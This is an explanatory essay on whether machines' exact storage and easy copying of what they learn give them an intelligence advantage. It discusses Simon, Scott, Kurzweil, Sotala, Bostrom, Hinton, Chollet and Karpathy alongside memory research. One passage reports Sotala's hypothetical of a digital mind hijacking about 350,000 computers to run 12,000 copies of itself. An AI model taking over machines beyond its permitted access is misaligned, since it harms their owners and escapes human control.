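# Machine and human memory for facts, and whether the difference gives machines an advantage in intelligence

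## What it means for a person or a machine to know a fact

Computers store information quickly and exactly and pass it on by copying, while people learn facts slowly, forget many of them, and have to teach them to others. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that this difference will help machines overtake people. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave it as a reason to expect machines much more intelligent than humans, perhaps soon.

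A person who wants to learn 5,000 facts, such as the English meanings of 5,000 Hungarian words, usually spends months repeating them, testing herself and relearning the ones she forgets. A friend who wants to know them too must start from the beginning. A computer stores the same list as a file. At about twenty characters for each word and its meaning, the file is about 100,000 characters long, and an ordinary laptop can write it to disk in well under a second. A second laptop can have a copy a moment later.

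Whether the laptop now knows any Hungarian vocabulary depends on what we ask it to do. A simple search program that only compares whole entries returns *könyvtár* every time someone types *library*, but it finds nothing for *libraries*, because the file has no such entry. The learner would hardly notice the difference between the two questions.

### How people hold facts

Psychologists divide human memory into a small store and a large one. The small one, working memory, holds whatever a person has in mind at the moment. Herbert Simon, in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), called it short-term memory and put its capacity at about seven items, or two if the person does almost any other task between hearing the items and repeating them. Nick Bostrom gives a lower figure, four or five items, in *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over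 biological agents*.

Simon considered long-term memory virtually unlimited, since people keep adding miscellaneous facts to it for most of their lives. But storing new information is slow. He estimated that it takes about eight seconds per chunk, a familiar unit that memory handles as one item. "CAT" is one chunk to a reader of English, while "QUV" is three. Similarly, the Hungarian word *könyvtár* is a string of eight letters to a beginner, but two chunks to someone who already knows *könyv* (book) and *tár* (store).

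A person with a fact in long-term memory may be able to recall it, which means producing it when asked, or only to recognize it when shown, which is less demanding. Simon cites an experiment by Roger Shepard in which people saw a very long series of photographs and could afterwards very reliably pick out the ones they had seen. On Simon's account, they could do this because they had to store only enough cues to tell one picture from another. A learner who can pick *könyvtár* out of four options may still be unable to remember it when she has to write it down. Recall is therefore the fair test for comparing her with a file.

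### Ordinary computer memory

A computer's main memory is a long row of numbered places, each holding a symbol from a fixed set. In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report for the US Army, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann planned a machine with 4,096 such places, numbered serially, each for a "word" of 40 binary digits. A program was to use a word's number to fetch it at any time, ideally within 5 to 50 microseconds, and to overwrite it about as fast. (At eight binary digits per character, the Hungarian list would need nearly five times that memory.) Numbered locations are now basic to computing. Priestley and Haigh traced their history and found that the idea took shape in stages during the 1940s.

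An entry's number, or address, lets a program find a stored fact with little computation. If an index gives the address of the entry for *library*, the program can go straight to it without reading the other 4,999 entries.

Machine memory is exact for a different reason. Burks and colleagues favoured binary digits partly because the storage tube they had in mind only had to tell two states apart, rather than measure how much charge sat at a given spot. A charge that has drifted a little still counts as the same digit, so small disturbances do not build up as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy.

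Digits do still flip occasionally, and component failures were a serious problem in early machines. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes two relay computers with a total of 8,900 relays, two or three of which failed on a typical day. The machines could detect the failures, but when they were running unattended at night or over a weekend, a detected failure often halted the computation. Hamming's remedy was to add extra digits that let the machine locate the error.

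His worked example stores the number 12 as 0111100. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the number itself. Positions 1, 2 and 4 carry check digits, and each of these makes the count of 1s even within its own group:

- the first group is positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- the second is positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- the third is positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the fifth digit flips, the seven digits become 0111000. The first group now has an odd number of 1s, the second is still even, and the third is odd. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even, from right to left, gives 101, which is binary for five, so the machine flips the fifth digit back. The scheme uses seven digits to hold four digits of information, and it fails if two of the seven flip. An eighth digit lets the machine detect a double flip but not correct it.

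Current hardware still uses versions of this idea. *Unraveling codes* (2024) describes DDR5, a recent standard for memory chips, in which the chip itself corrects errors in a single digit. Large systems need this correction. Schroeder and Pinheiro (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, analysed two and a half years of records from a large fleet of servers and described memory errors as a common form of hardware failure. *Cerberus* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer equipment, where any one chip is highly reliable but errors across a big installation add up to a rate that engineers cannot ignore. So "perfect" is slightly too strong a word even for files, though it is accurate enough for a vocabulary list.

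Copying needs hardly any extra machinery when a memory has numbered places and exact symbols. The computer reads the symbol at one address and writes the same symbol at another. It can copy Hungarian words or a bank's accounts this way without anyone having to understand them. The original is unchanged, and a copy of the copy is as accurate as the first. But no one can read *könyvtár* off an address in a Hungarian learner's brain, so she has to say the word aloud, and her friend has to memorise it from scratch.

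### Three places where a language model can have a fact

The current debate centres on language models, which are neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They run on ordinary computers, but they do not hold facts the way a file does. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, distinguishes three places where such a model can hold a fact.

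One is the weights, also called parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. They hold whatever the model learned in training. To put the Hungarian list there, a developer would use fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new material. The training program runs the pairs through the network and shifts the weights a little each time to make the right word more probable. The adjustment for *könyvtár* changes numbers that are also used for the other words on the list and for much of what the model learned before, so there is no separate entry for *library*.

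When a user asks a trained language model for the Hungarian word for *library*, the model computes probabilities for what comes next. If the training went well, *könyvtár* gets nearly all of the probability, and *könyvesbolt* (bookshop) may get some of the rest. Liang and colleagues describe knowledge in weights as probability distributions rather than precise records, and they link this to the false statements that models produce when they lack definite evidence. They also note that the weights stop changing when training ends, so later events are missing from them.

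A fact can also be in the context window, which is the text that the model can read at once, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents that came with it. Someone could paste in all 5,000 pairs along with the question, and the model could use them without any change to its weights. The list should fit easily, since it would take up tens of thousands of tokens (the word-pieces in which models process text), and Liang and colleagues put the windows of leading models in late 2025 at the scale of millions. But long inputs take a lot of computation to process, and a model may not use a fact that is in its window. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several evaluations in which models made poorer use of evidence from the middle of a very long text, even when the window was larger. The list also has no effect on the next conversation unless someone supplies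 it again.

The last place is an outside store, such as a database or a folder of documents, which the model reaches by retrieval. A search program finds the entries that seem relevant to the question and places them in the context window. As *Memory in Large Language Models* points out, this makes it harder to separate the store from the window, because the model can use a retrieved entry only once it is in the window. Retrieval can therefore fail even when the store is accurate, because the search may return the wrong entry, or return the right one along with many irrelevant ones.

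The difference is clearest when a fact needs correcting. Suppose the list has a misprint at entry 3,112. In an outside store, the facts are what *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls "visible and editable discrete units", so someone can find the entry, fix it, and keep a record of the change. If the misprint went into the weights, there is no entry to edit. In their survey *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) judged memory inside the model harder to locate and correct, with retraining as one possible remedy, and rated it the weakest of the kinds they compared for auditing and deletion.

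"Computers remember perfectly" is nearly true of files, but that doesn't make it true of facts in a model's weights. How often models get such facts wrong has to be measured. The two are easy to confuse because the weights are themselves numbers in a file, which a computer stores as exactly as any other. The model's owner can copy that file to a thousand machines without changing a digit, but if the original tends to give the Hungarian for *library* as *könyvesbolt*, which means "bookshop", every copy will have the same tendency.

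### The argument from memory, in four steps

With these distinctions in hand, the argument that memory gives machines an advantage comes to four steps:

1. People learn facts slowly.
2. Machines store facts cheaply.
3. Machines can put the facts they store to use.
4. What one machine has learned, all the others can have.

For the Hungarian file, the first two steps need little defence, but the word "store" can change meaning between steps. The evidence for step 2 is usually about files, which are exact and take few resources but do nothing by themselves. Step 3 requires generalisation (applying what was learned to cases outside the material), such as coping with *libraries* when the entry reads *library*, and Liang and colleagues attribute this to the weights. Someone who supports step 2 with files and step 3 with weights has not yet described a single machine that does both. Retrieval is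 the obvious solution, since it leaves the facts in a file and lets the model work on them through the context window. Experiments must settle whether it works well enough.

Step 4 is easy when it only involves sending another machine a file, or a complete set of weights that won't overwrite anything the machine has learned. It is harder when a thousand copies of a model have each learned something different and every copy is supposed to end up with all of it. In Hinton's account, identical copies train on different data and then average the changes to their weights. Bostrom, in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Summaries of the idea tend to omit his caveat that direct transfer needs a shared format, so it would not work between just any two machine intelligences.

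People who say that memory favours machines can mean claims of very different strength. The weakest is the storage claim, that machines store, recall and copy facts far more easily than people. It depends on steps 1 and 2, and only on the easy version of step 4. The usefulness claim adds that this ease makes machines better at work that depends on knowledge, such as translation or legal research. It also depends on step 3, at least for the work in question, and on whichever version of step 4 that work requires. A firm can get a hundred identical translators by copying one, but if it wants each of them to learn every evening from what the others did that day, it needs either a shared store or some way of merging weights.

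The strongest claim, the decisive-advantage claim, is that memory and copying are a main reason why machines will surpass people in general. It requires all four steps, and step 3 has to apply well beyond the stored facts and the jobs that plainly depend on them. It also requires a clear definition of "surpass". *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) uses a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It distinguishes this from an agent's total power to achieve its goals, which also depends on allies and resources. A thousand copies of a good translator can do a thousand times the work, which increases their combined power without making any copy more intelligent.

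Machines might surpass people mostly because of advantages other than memory. The decisive-advantage claim would then be false, because it requires memory to be "a main reason". Bostrom lists ten advantages that he expects digital minds to have, and only three of them (storage capacity, duplicability and memory sharing) involve holding or copying what a mind has learned. The others include faster components, room for far more of them, and software that its makers can edit. Besides sharing, Hinton cites a learning procedure that scales better than any yet found for analog hardware.

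## The case that memory and copying give machines a large advantage

Herbert Simon made the argument from copying in his 1983 chapter "Why Should Machines Learn?" He used it to support his doubt that there was much point in giving computers the human way of learning, a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept now.

His reason, as Scott restates it in *Learning* (1983), was that people learn tediously and inefficiently, and that expertise takes a long time to pass from one person to another. Once one program has the knowledge, it can easily be copied to any number of other machines. A programmer could therefore write the knowledge in once, and no machine would ever have to study. This argument is clearly right for a vocabulary list.

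### Scott's reply

Paul Scott, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, answered that Simon had assumed, without showing it, that programmers can put knowledge into a machine more easily than the machine can learn it.

In 1983 the usual method was to build an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules to cases in one field. That took at least two people, a specialist and a "knowledge engineer" who turned the specialist's expertise into rules. The work was slow, and much of what the specialist knew never reached the engineer because the specialist couldn't put it into words. Scott gave the example of a chess grandmaster, who can't write out a procedure for playing as he does. Similarly, a good translator from Hungarian could dictate the vocabulary list but would have trouble explaining why one of two near-synonyms is wrong in a given sentence.

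Scott thought that producing a human expert takes much less effort and usually works even with a poor teacher, because the students do almost all the work. They practise on toy problems and form their own concepts, including some the teacher could never have stated. He argued that if they didn't, programming a machine to write programs would be as easy as teaching an introductory programming course, but in 1983 it was enormously harder.

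Scott conceded that a machine might need as long as a person to gain this kind of experience, but only one machine would have to gain it. Its owner could then make a thousand copies of it, including the part of its skill that nobody can teach, whereas every human expert has to gain the experience individually. Scott concluded that copying and learning are complements, because copying spreads knowledge that only learning can create.

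Scott also borrowed a distinction from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who separated intelligent performance from the ability to acquire it. A hand-built expert system can perform intelligently, but the ability to acquire that performance stays with its designer. Copies of such a system can do the same tasks but cannot learn new ones, whereas every copy of a system that learns can both perform and keep learning.

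Learning can also introduce faults, which copying then spreads. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Scott discusses for a different purpose, got worse at beating strong opponents after learning from games against weak ones.

Simon allowed an exception that now matters more than his rule. He granted that a system would need to learn if its structure was too complex for anyone to change by hand in practice, even if they knew exactly what it ought to know. This fairly describes a neural network with billions of weights. Developers have to train it, but only once, and then they can copy the result. The ease of copying, which Simon used as an argument against machine learning, is therefore now one of the better arguments for it.

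Scott's paper also gives a reason to store large numbers of facts, which is that a fact can be useless when someone learns it and become useful later. A visitor to a strange town may notice where the public library is and have no use for this until someone asks him the way. This favours a machine with a large disk, which can keep every fact, over a person with a few spare hours a week, who has to guess which ones will be worth memorising.

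### Kurzweil's French and his speech recogniser

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose companies built speech recognition software, argued that being able to copy what they learn would help machines overtake people. He made this argument in a chapter of *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002) and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). If he learns French, he can't download it to anyone else, so the next person has to study it from the beginning. A speech recogniser also needs long training, but only once, because other computers can then load the finished patterns in seconds.

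Suppose one person needs effort *L* to learn something, so *n* people need *n* × *L*. If training one machine takes effort *T* and making each copy takes *c*, then *n* machines take *T* + *n* × *c*. Since *c* is close to zero, the machines take less total effort once *n* is larger than about *T* / *L*. A machine that takes 100,000 times as much effort to train as a person learns very inefficiently, but training and copying it still takes less effort than training a million people. The saving disappears when only one expert is needed, as with the filing habits of a particular office, because the training effort is not spread across many copies.

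Kurzweil added that machines can recall billions of facts exactly. That is true of files, but not of the trained patterns in a speech recogniser, which often gets words wrong. But Kurzweil was describing a future machine that would combine the human ability to recognise patterns and use language with everything computers could already do. It would understand a book as well as a person does, remember it as exactly as a database does, and pass all of it to another machine in one copy operation.

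A machine that had exact recall, could be copied easily, and matched people at everything else would be ahead of us almost by definition. But matching people at everything else is the difficult part, and neither exact recall nor copying explains how a machine would do it.

### Memory on longer lists of advantages

In his 2012 survey of the advantages of digital minds, meaning minds that run on a computer, Sotala compared raising a child with copying a digital mind. A human child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades to become productive. Raising one in the United States costs an average of $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Copying a digital mind would take very little time and cost nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it.

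The need for that hardware limits how many copies can run, as one of Sotala's estimates shows. He imagined a digital mind that hijacks other people's computers, and asked how many copies it could run if it took over about 350,000 machines, as the largest malware networks of the time had. He assumed personal computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and a mind that needs 10¹³ operations a second. This gave 12,000 copies, or one for roughly every 29 computers. All 350,000 machines could have stored the Hungarian list without their owners noticing, because a file only takes up storage space, while a running mind also needs processors.

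Following the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala argues that owners would keep making copies as long as each one earned more than it cost to run, so wages would fall towards the price of the hardware. Each copy would be poor, but together they would control a great deal of wealth. This is an argument about collective power rather than intelligence, and that power would depend on how well the copies cooperated in using their wealth.

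Sotala also considers copying only part of a mind. If skills come in self-contained modules, a mind that has mastered a skill can share that module with all the others, and a whole population could rely on a few modules for nearly all its skills. Sotala says this would work only if minds were easy to understand and modify. Present neural networks are not very promising for this, because the weights that store a model's knowledge of Hungarian also store much else.

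Sotala's survey covers copying at length but has little about memory. It divides the advantages of digital minds into four groups: better hardware, the ability to improve themselves, cooperation, and freedom from various human handicaps. Copying and the transfer of skills come under cooperation. Memory appears only under hardware, where Sotala suggests that more parallel processing could act like a larger working memory and let a mind take more into account when making a decision. He doesn't discuss the ability to store ten thousand dates.

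In the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom lists storage as a separate hardware advantage of machines, and includes duplication and shared memory among the software advantages. He could reach his conclusion without these three, because the others on his list, such as speed and editable software, would give a mind a large advantage even if it had to learn as slowly as people do.

Counting entries understates the importance of copying, though, because copying makes some of the other advantages easier to use. Editing a mind is dangerous if there is only one of it. Sotala describes how a digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself, try a different modification on each, test them over a long period, and delete the ones that came out worse. A human mind transferred to a computer could also save a copy of itself while rested and restart from that copy whenever it got tired.

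### Hinton's mortal and immortal computers

Geoffrey Hinton puts much more weight on copying than Sotala or Bostrom does. He had always believed that making digital systems work more like brains would make them smarter. Then, as he recalled in a 2026 podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he suddenly realised that they already had something "much better than our brains", which was the ability to share what they learn.

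Hinton set out the background in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a lecture he gave in Cambridge on 25 May 2023. The university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarises it in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). One path is the digital computer, which can run exactly the same computation as another computer with different physical parts. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it makes the model what Hinton calls immortal. If a fire destroys the computer, the owner can load the weights onto another one.

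The other path is analog hardware that uses very little power and learns to exploit its own physical quirks. Hinton calls this mortal computation. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a paper on a learning method that might suit such hardware, explains that the computation is called mortal because software and hardware are no longer clearly separate, so the knowledge disappears when the hardware fails. In one of his lectures, Hinton described mortal computers as much more efficient than digital ones but less powerful.

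What one analog chip learns can't be copied to another, because the learned settings correct for the first chip's own flaws. Suppose an amplifier on the first chip runs 10% too strong. During training, the learning procedure turns down the connection that feeds it to about 0.91 of the normal setting, which makes the output right. If an engineer copies that setting to a second chip, where the corresponding amplifier runs 10% too weak, the output is 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.82 of what it should be. A chip with billions of such connections, each wrong by its own amount, would probably produce nonsense.

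Transferring knowledge between brains is even harder. In two copies of a digital network, weight number 4,017 joins the same two units, so its value in one copy can be put in the same place in the other. Brains have no shared numbering, because neurons and their connections differ from person to person. Even if a surgeon could read the strength of every connection in the Hungarian learner's brain, which no one can, her friend's brain would have no matching set of connections to receive them.

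Language is the remaining way to pass on what a brain holds, and it is slow. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.

Copies of a digital network can skip the sentences and exchange their weight changes instead. Every copy then applies the average:

new weight = old weight + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change *n*) / *n*

Suppose a weight is 0.500 in three identical copies of a model. The first copy's data would increase the weight by 0.040, the second copy's would decrease it by 0.010, and the third copy's would leave it unchanged. The average is an increase of 0.010, so all three copies set the weight to 0.510. They are still identical and can repeat the process with new data.

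If the copies average their adjustments after every small training step, the result is the adjustment that one model would have made after processing all the data together. A thousand copies can therefore train on a library in roughly the time one copy needs for a thousandth of it, not counting the time they spend communicating. Hinton compares this to a thousand students who each take a different university course and all end up knowing the content of every course.

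The students in his comparison learn separately for years before anyone checks what they know, and averaging is less reliable for copies that have been apart that long. After many separate steps, the average of the copies may not match what one model would have learned from all the data. In the example, the first copy needed a weight of 0.540 and got 0.510. If it had been one of a thousand copies, and the only one whose data required a change, its change of 0.040 would have shrunk to 0.00004. Experiments are needed to show whether copies can merge what they learn over a long period apart.

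### Working through Hinton's numbers

In the 2026 podcast, Hinton said that copies of a model with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*). At 100 bits a sentence, that is about ten billion sentences. Someone who heard one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years to hear that many. A network link that carries 100 billion bits a second could move the same amount in ten seconds.

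Hinton's figures vary. On another occasion he spoke of an exchange of a billion bits, ten million times as many as in a sentence. According to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he said in June 2025 that averaging weights makes digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. Elsewhere he has said billions of times. The differences hardly affect the argument, since even the smallest ratio is enormous.

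A more serious problem is that the comparison counts bits differently for people and machines. A sentence of a hundred letters takes up 800 bits in an ordinary text file, at eight bits a letter. The count falls to near 100 only if one leaves out whatever a reader could have guessed from the preceding words. Hinton's figure for the machines counts about one bit for each connection, whether or not the copy learned anything there.

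The number of bits that copies send each other is a poor measure of how much they learn. At eight bits a character, the vocabulary list comes to about 800,000 bits. If one copy of a model with a trillion connections studies the list and sends all its weight changes to the others, it transmits about a trillion bits, but they can't contain more information about Hungarian than the list did. Sending the list itself would have taken less than a millionth of the traffic. The weight changes do save the other copies the work of training on the list, which may well be worth the extra traffic.

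The figure for people is also too low because, as Scott pointed out, students do most of the work of learning themselves. If someone who knows *könyv* and *tár* hears that together they make the word for a library, she can guess what other compounds mean without further sentences. The hundred bits cover only what the speaker supplies, but much of what the listener ends up knowing comes from what she already knew. Allowing for this makes Hinton's ratio smaller, perhaps by a lot, but machines would still be far ahead in moving what they have learned from one place to another.

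Hinton has compared digital copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. A critic writing for the Korean news site OhmyNews replied that today's chatbots don't learn from their users in real time (*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). Developers do nearly all the training before they release a new version, and what looks like learning in a conversation is usually stored text that the model reads again. This is a fair correction about chatbots in use, but it doesn't affect Hinton's point about training, where copies do study different data and pool the results.

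### Which claim each author makes

Simon made only the storage claim. He thought that copying gave programmers a reason to avoid machine learning, which doesn't imply that machines will outdo people. Scott made the usefulness claim, at least for expert work, when he called the ability to copy hard-won experience the one enormous advantage a machine expert has over a human expert.

Sotala and Bostrom also make the usefulness claim, and both take seriously the possibility that machines will surpass people in general. But they expect this to come from many advantages together, and long-term storage of facts is a minor one. Copying is a stronger candidate for a main reason, especially in Sotala's survey, where it multiplies the workforce and makes self-improvement safer. However, the advantage he derives from copying is mostly collective power.

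Kurzweil claims that memory and copying will give machines a decisive advantage if they first match people at the things people do well. Without that condition, his evidence supports only the claim that these abilities are useful.

Hinton comes closest to saying outright that the advantage is decisive. He thinks machines are much better than brains at sharing knowledge, and the abstract of his Bristol lecture gives this as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. He also answers the complaint that stored facts do nothing by themselves, because the copies in his argument share weights. In the same lecture he described a tiny language model from 1985 that stored no sentences but could still complete ones it had never seen. Copying a network like that passes on some ability to generalise along with the facts.

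Being more intelligent is different from knowing thousands of times more, and Hinton gives other reasons to expect it of machines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports a conversation in which Hinton predicted that AI would become much more intelligent than people, because it can make up and test its own mathematical conjectures and because a language model can improve by finding contradictions among its own beliefs. He thought that models could get "hugely smarter without a lot more data" in this way. A single copy could do that without sharing anything with other copies or storing new facts.

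## The case that remembering is not the same as being intelligent

Some writers go further than Hinton and argue that a large memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, and may even hinder it.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the most exact version of this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. By this definition, if two learners start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one who ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

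Suppose three students are learning how to say "in" in Hungarian, which adds an ending to the noun, so *házban* means "in a house" and *kertben* means "in a garden". The first student sees six such words, works out that the choice between *-ban* and *-ben* depends on the vowels in the noun, and gets *városban* ("in a city") right the first time. The second needs two hundred examples before she can do this. The third has a complete list of Hungarian nouns with their endings and looks each one up. All three may get full marks in a test. On Chollet's definition, the first student is more intelligent than the second, and the third has shown no intelligence, because nothing in the test was new to her.

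Chollet also gives a formula. Each task contributes roughly this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He then averages over many tasks, giving more weight to those that matter more. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the start. Experience is the new, relevant information it received in training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest rule that fits the training examples.

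Chollet measures these shares by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that gets the Hungarian endings right has 1,000 digits, and 500 of them are still missing in this sense, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Suppose the first two students both reach a skill of 1 and have priors of 0.2. If the first student's experience is 0.3, she scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), which is 1. If the second needs the same information repeated until her experience reaches 0.8, she scores 0.5. The third student's list leaves nothing to work out, so her generalisation difficulty is zero, which makes her score zero.

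This is why Chollet thinks test results can mislead. Developers can raise a program's skill by building in the answers or adding training data. He describes a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With enough examples, it could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would not have improved. His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

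We usually take a strong chess player to be intelligent because no one is born knowing chess, so she must have been good at learning it. That inference doesn't hold for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way. Chollet writes that a program containing a solution written by an engineer is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that hold a mathematical proof.

Chollet's formula complicates Hinton's argument about sharing. When a thousand copies of a model pool what they have learned, each copy becomes more skilled, but each also gains the experience of all thousand copies, and the formula divides by experience. Pooling can therefore make a system far more capable while leaving its intelligence, by Chollet's measure, unchanged.

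This counts against Hinton only if we accept Chollet's definition. Chollet says that other definitions may be equally valid and that he wanted one that would be useful for research. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Sotala uses an older definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which a system that achieves more because it knows more is more intelligent. Chollet also grants that skill is the right thing to measure when we care only about the task itself. For example, someone who needs a contract translated doesn't need to know how many examples the translator learned from.

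Chollet's definition also doesn't treat a large memory as a handicap. He counts memory as part of intelligence, and knowledge that is irrelevant to a task barely counts against a system in his formula, adding only the overhead of indexing and searching it. His definition therefore supports the claim that memory isn't sufficient for intelligence, but not the claim that a large memory hinders it.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

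Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made that argument in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in October 2025 as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that training on internet text gives a model knowledge and, separately, builds general procedures for solving problems, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in the context window. He thinks the knowledge is probably holding models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

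Karpathy considers poor human memory "a feature". He said a language model can memorise a random string after one or two passes of training, while no person could recite a sequence of random numbers after a single reading. Because people can't store everything, they have to look for patterns, which a system that can store every string has less need to do. Someone learning Hungarian who struggles to memorise 5,000 words as separate strings of letters, for example, has a reason to notice that *könyvtár* and *könyvesbolt* both begin with the word for "book".

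Patel offered children as further evidence. They are extremely good at learning languages, yet they later remember nothing of their earliest years. Models can recite Wikipedia pages but are slow to pick up abstract concepts. This suggests that fast learning doesn't require a good memory for facts. It is only weak evidence that forgetting makes children learn fast, since they differ from adults and language models in many other ways.

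Karpathy would like to strip most of the knowledge out of models and keep what he calls the cognitive core, meaning the procedures for thinking. He guessed that a core with a billion parameters could be very good, compared with about a trillion in the leading models of the time. He thought the larger models wasted much of their extra capacity on compressing training data in which a typical page is junk. The core would recognise when it didn't know a fact and look it up.

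Patel thought that even a billion parameters might be too many, since a model with 20 billion already did better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Karpathy would leave the model a basic curriculum and drop only the esoteric material, because a model that had to look up every fact couldn't, as he put it, "think in your head".

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that carrying fewer facts would save computation but did not accept that knowledge tends to get in the way. He imagined a version of himself who was just as clever in the abstract but knew far less, and concluded that he would "effectively be kind of dumb".

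The two men are partly arguing about different things. A billion-parameter core that reasoned as well as a model a thousand times its size would show that a large memory is unnecessary. To show that memory does harm, the core would have to reason better than an otherwise similar model that had kept its facts. In the interview, Karpathy relied mostly on intuition to argue that memory does harm, and he hedged with "probably" and "maybe".

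### Why brains might forget on purpose

Research on animals gives better evidence that keeping old information can do harm. Richards and Frankland (2017), in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, reviewed research on how brains forget and argued that memory exists to help an animal make good decisions, which sometimes requires forgetting.

Richards and Frankland doubt that brains forget because they run out of room. A human brain has 80 to 90 billion neurons, and they estimate that a tenth of these could reliably store about a billion separate memories, far more than most people seem to keep. They suggest that forgetting has two benefits other than freeing room.

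The first is flexibility when the world changes. In one experiment they describe, researchers taught flies that one smell came with an electric shock and another did not, then swapped the two. When the researchers blocked a protein involved in forgetting, flies remembered the first lesson longer and were worse at learning the second. When they made the protein more active, flies forgot sooner and relearned more easily.

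After mice had learned where to find a platform in a pool of water, researchers increased the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. This made the mice forget the location, and when the researchers moved the platform to the opposite side, these mice found it more efficiently than other mice did. In another task, mice learned which smell went with which place. Those with extra new neurons did better when the researchers reversed the pairs, but had no advantage in learning completely new pairs. So forgetting helped the mice learn only when an old lesson contradicted the new one.

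The second benefit is protection from overfitting, which happens when a model fits the chance details of its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Suppose you have ten slightly inaccurate measurements of points that lie along a straight line. A wiggly curve can pass through all ten measurements, while a straight line will narrowly miss most of them, but the straight line will usually predict an eleventh measurement better.

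Memories can go wrong in the same way. Knowable Magazine describes someone who remembers every detail of a dog bite in a park and so is not wary of a different dog in a different park. Richards and Frankland point out that it is more useful to remember that soccer balls are generally made of interlocking pentagons and hexagons than to remember the markings on each ball you have seen. Engineers do something comparable when they train neural networks with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the connections so that the network learns a simpler account of its data.

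But throwing away detail can also hurt generalisation, as Chollet shows with an example. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A learner that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. Chollet concludes that generalising requires storing information that looks useless at the time. Scott made a similar point with his visitor who happens to notice the public library.

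Which details to discard therefore depends on what comes next, which nobody knows in advance. An animal has to guess, because an old memory it keeps may continue to influence its behaviour. A system that can store details where they don't affect its behaviour until it needs them has much less reason to forget.

### The man who remembered too much

The usual human example of the drawbacks of memory is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter whose editor noticed that he never took notes. He met the psychologist Alexander Luria in 1926 and took memory tests for more than thirty years, according to *Solomon V. Shereshevsky* (Mecacci, 2013).

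In *The Making of Mind*, Luria writes that every word Shereshevsky heard or read turned into a vivid picture, often with a taste, a texture or a sound attached. To memorise a list, Shereshevsky placed the pictures along an imaginary street and then walked past them in either direction. Luria could find no limit to how much Shereshevsky remembered or for how long.

Ordinary reading gave him trouble. When he read that a man was leaning against a tree, he pictured a linden in a wood. The sentence then said the man was looking into a shop window, so he had to start again with a street. If someone read to him quickly, the pictures collided. Poetry was worse, and he struggled with words such as "nothing" and "infinity" because he could not see what they referred to.

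Richards and Frankland cite Shereshevsky as a sign that remembering everything has drawbacks. His case is enough to disprove the idea that a vast memory always brings understanding, but it can't show that his memory caused his difficulties. In Luria's account, the mental pictures that made his memories stick also interrupted his reading, so the same unusual imagination may explain both the memory and the difficulties. Fornazzari, Leggieri and colleagues (2018), in *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited*, suggest instead that he was autistic, and that this accounts for both his memory and his trouble with abstraction. This diagnosis is speculative, since he died in 1958.

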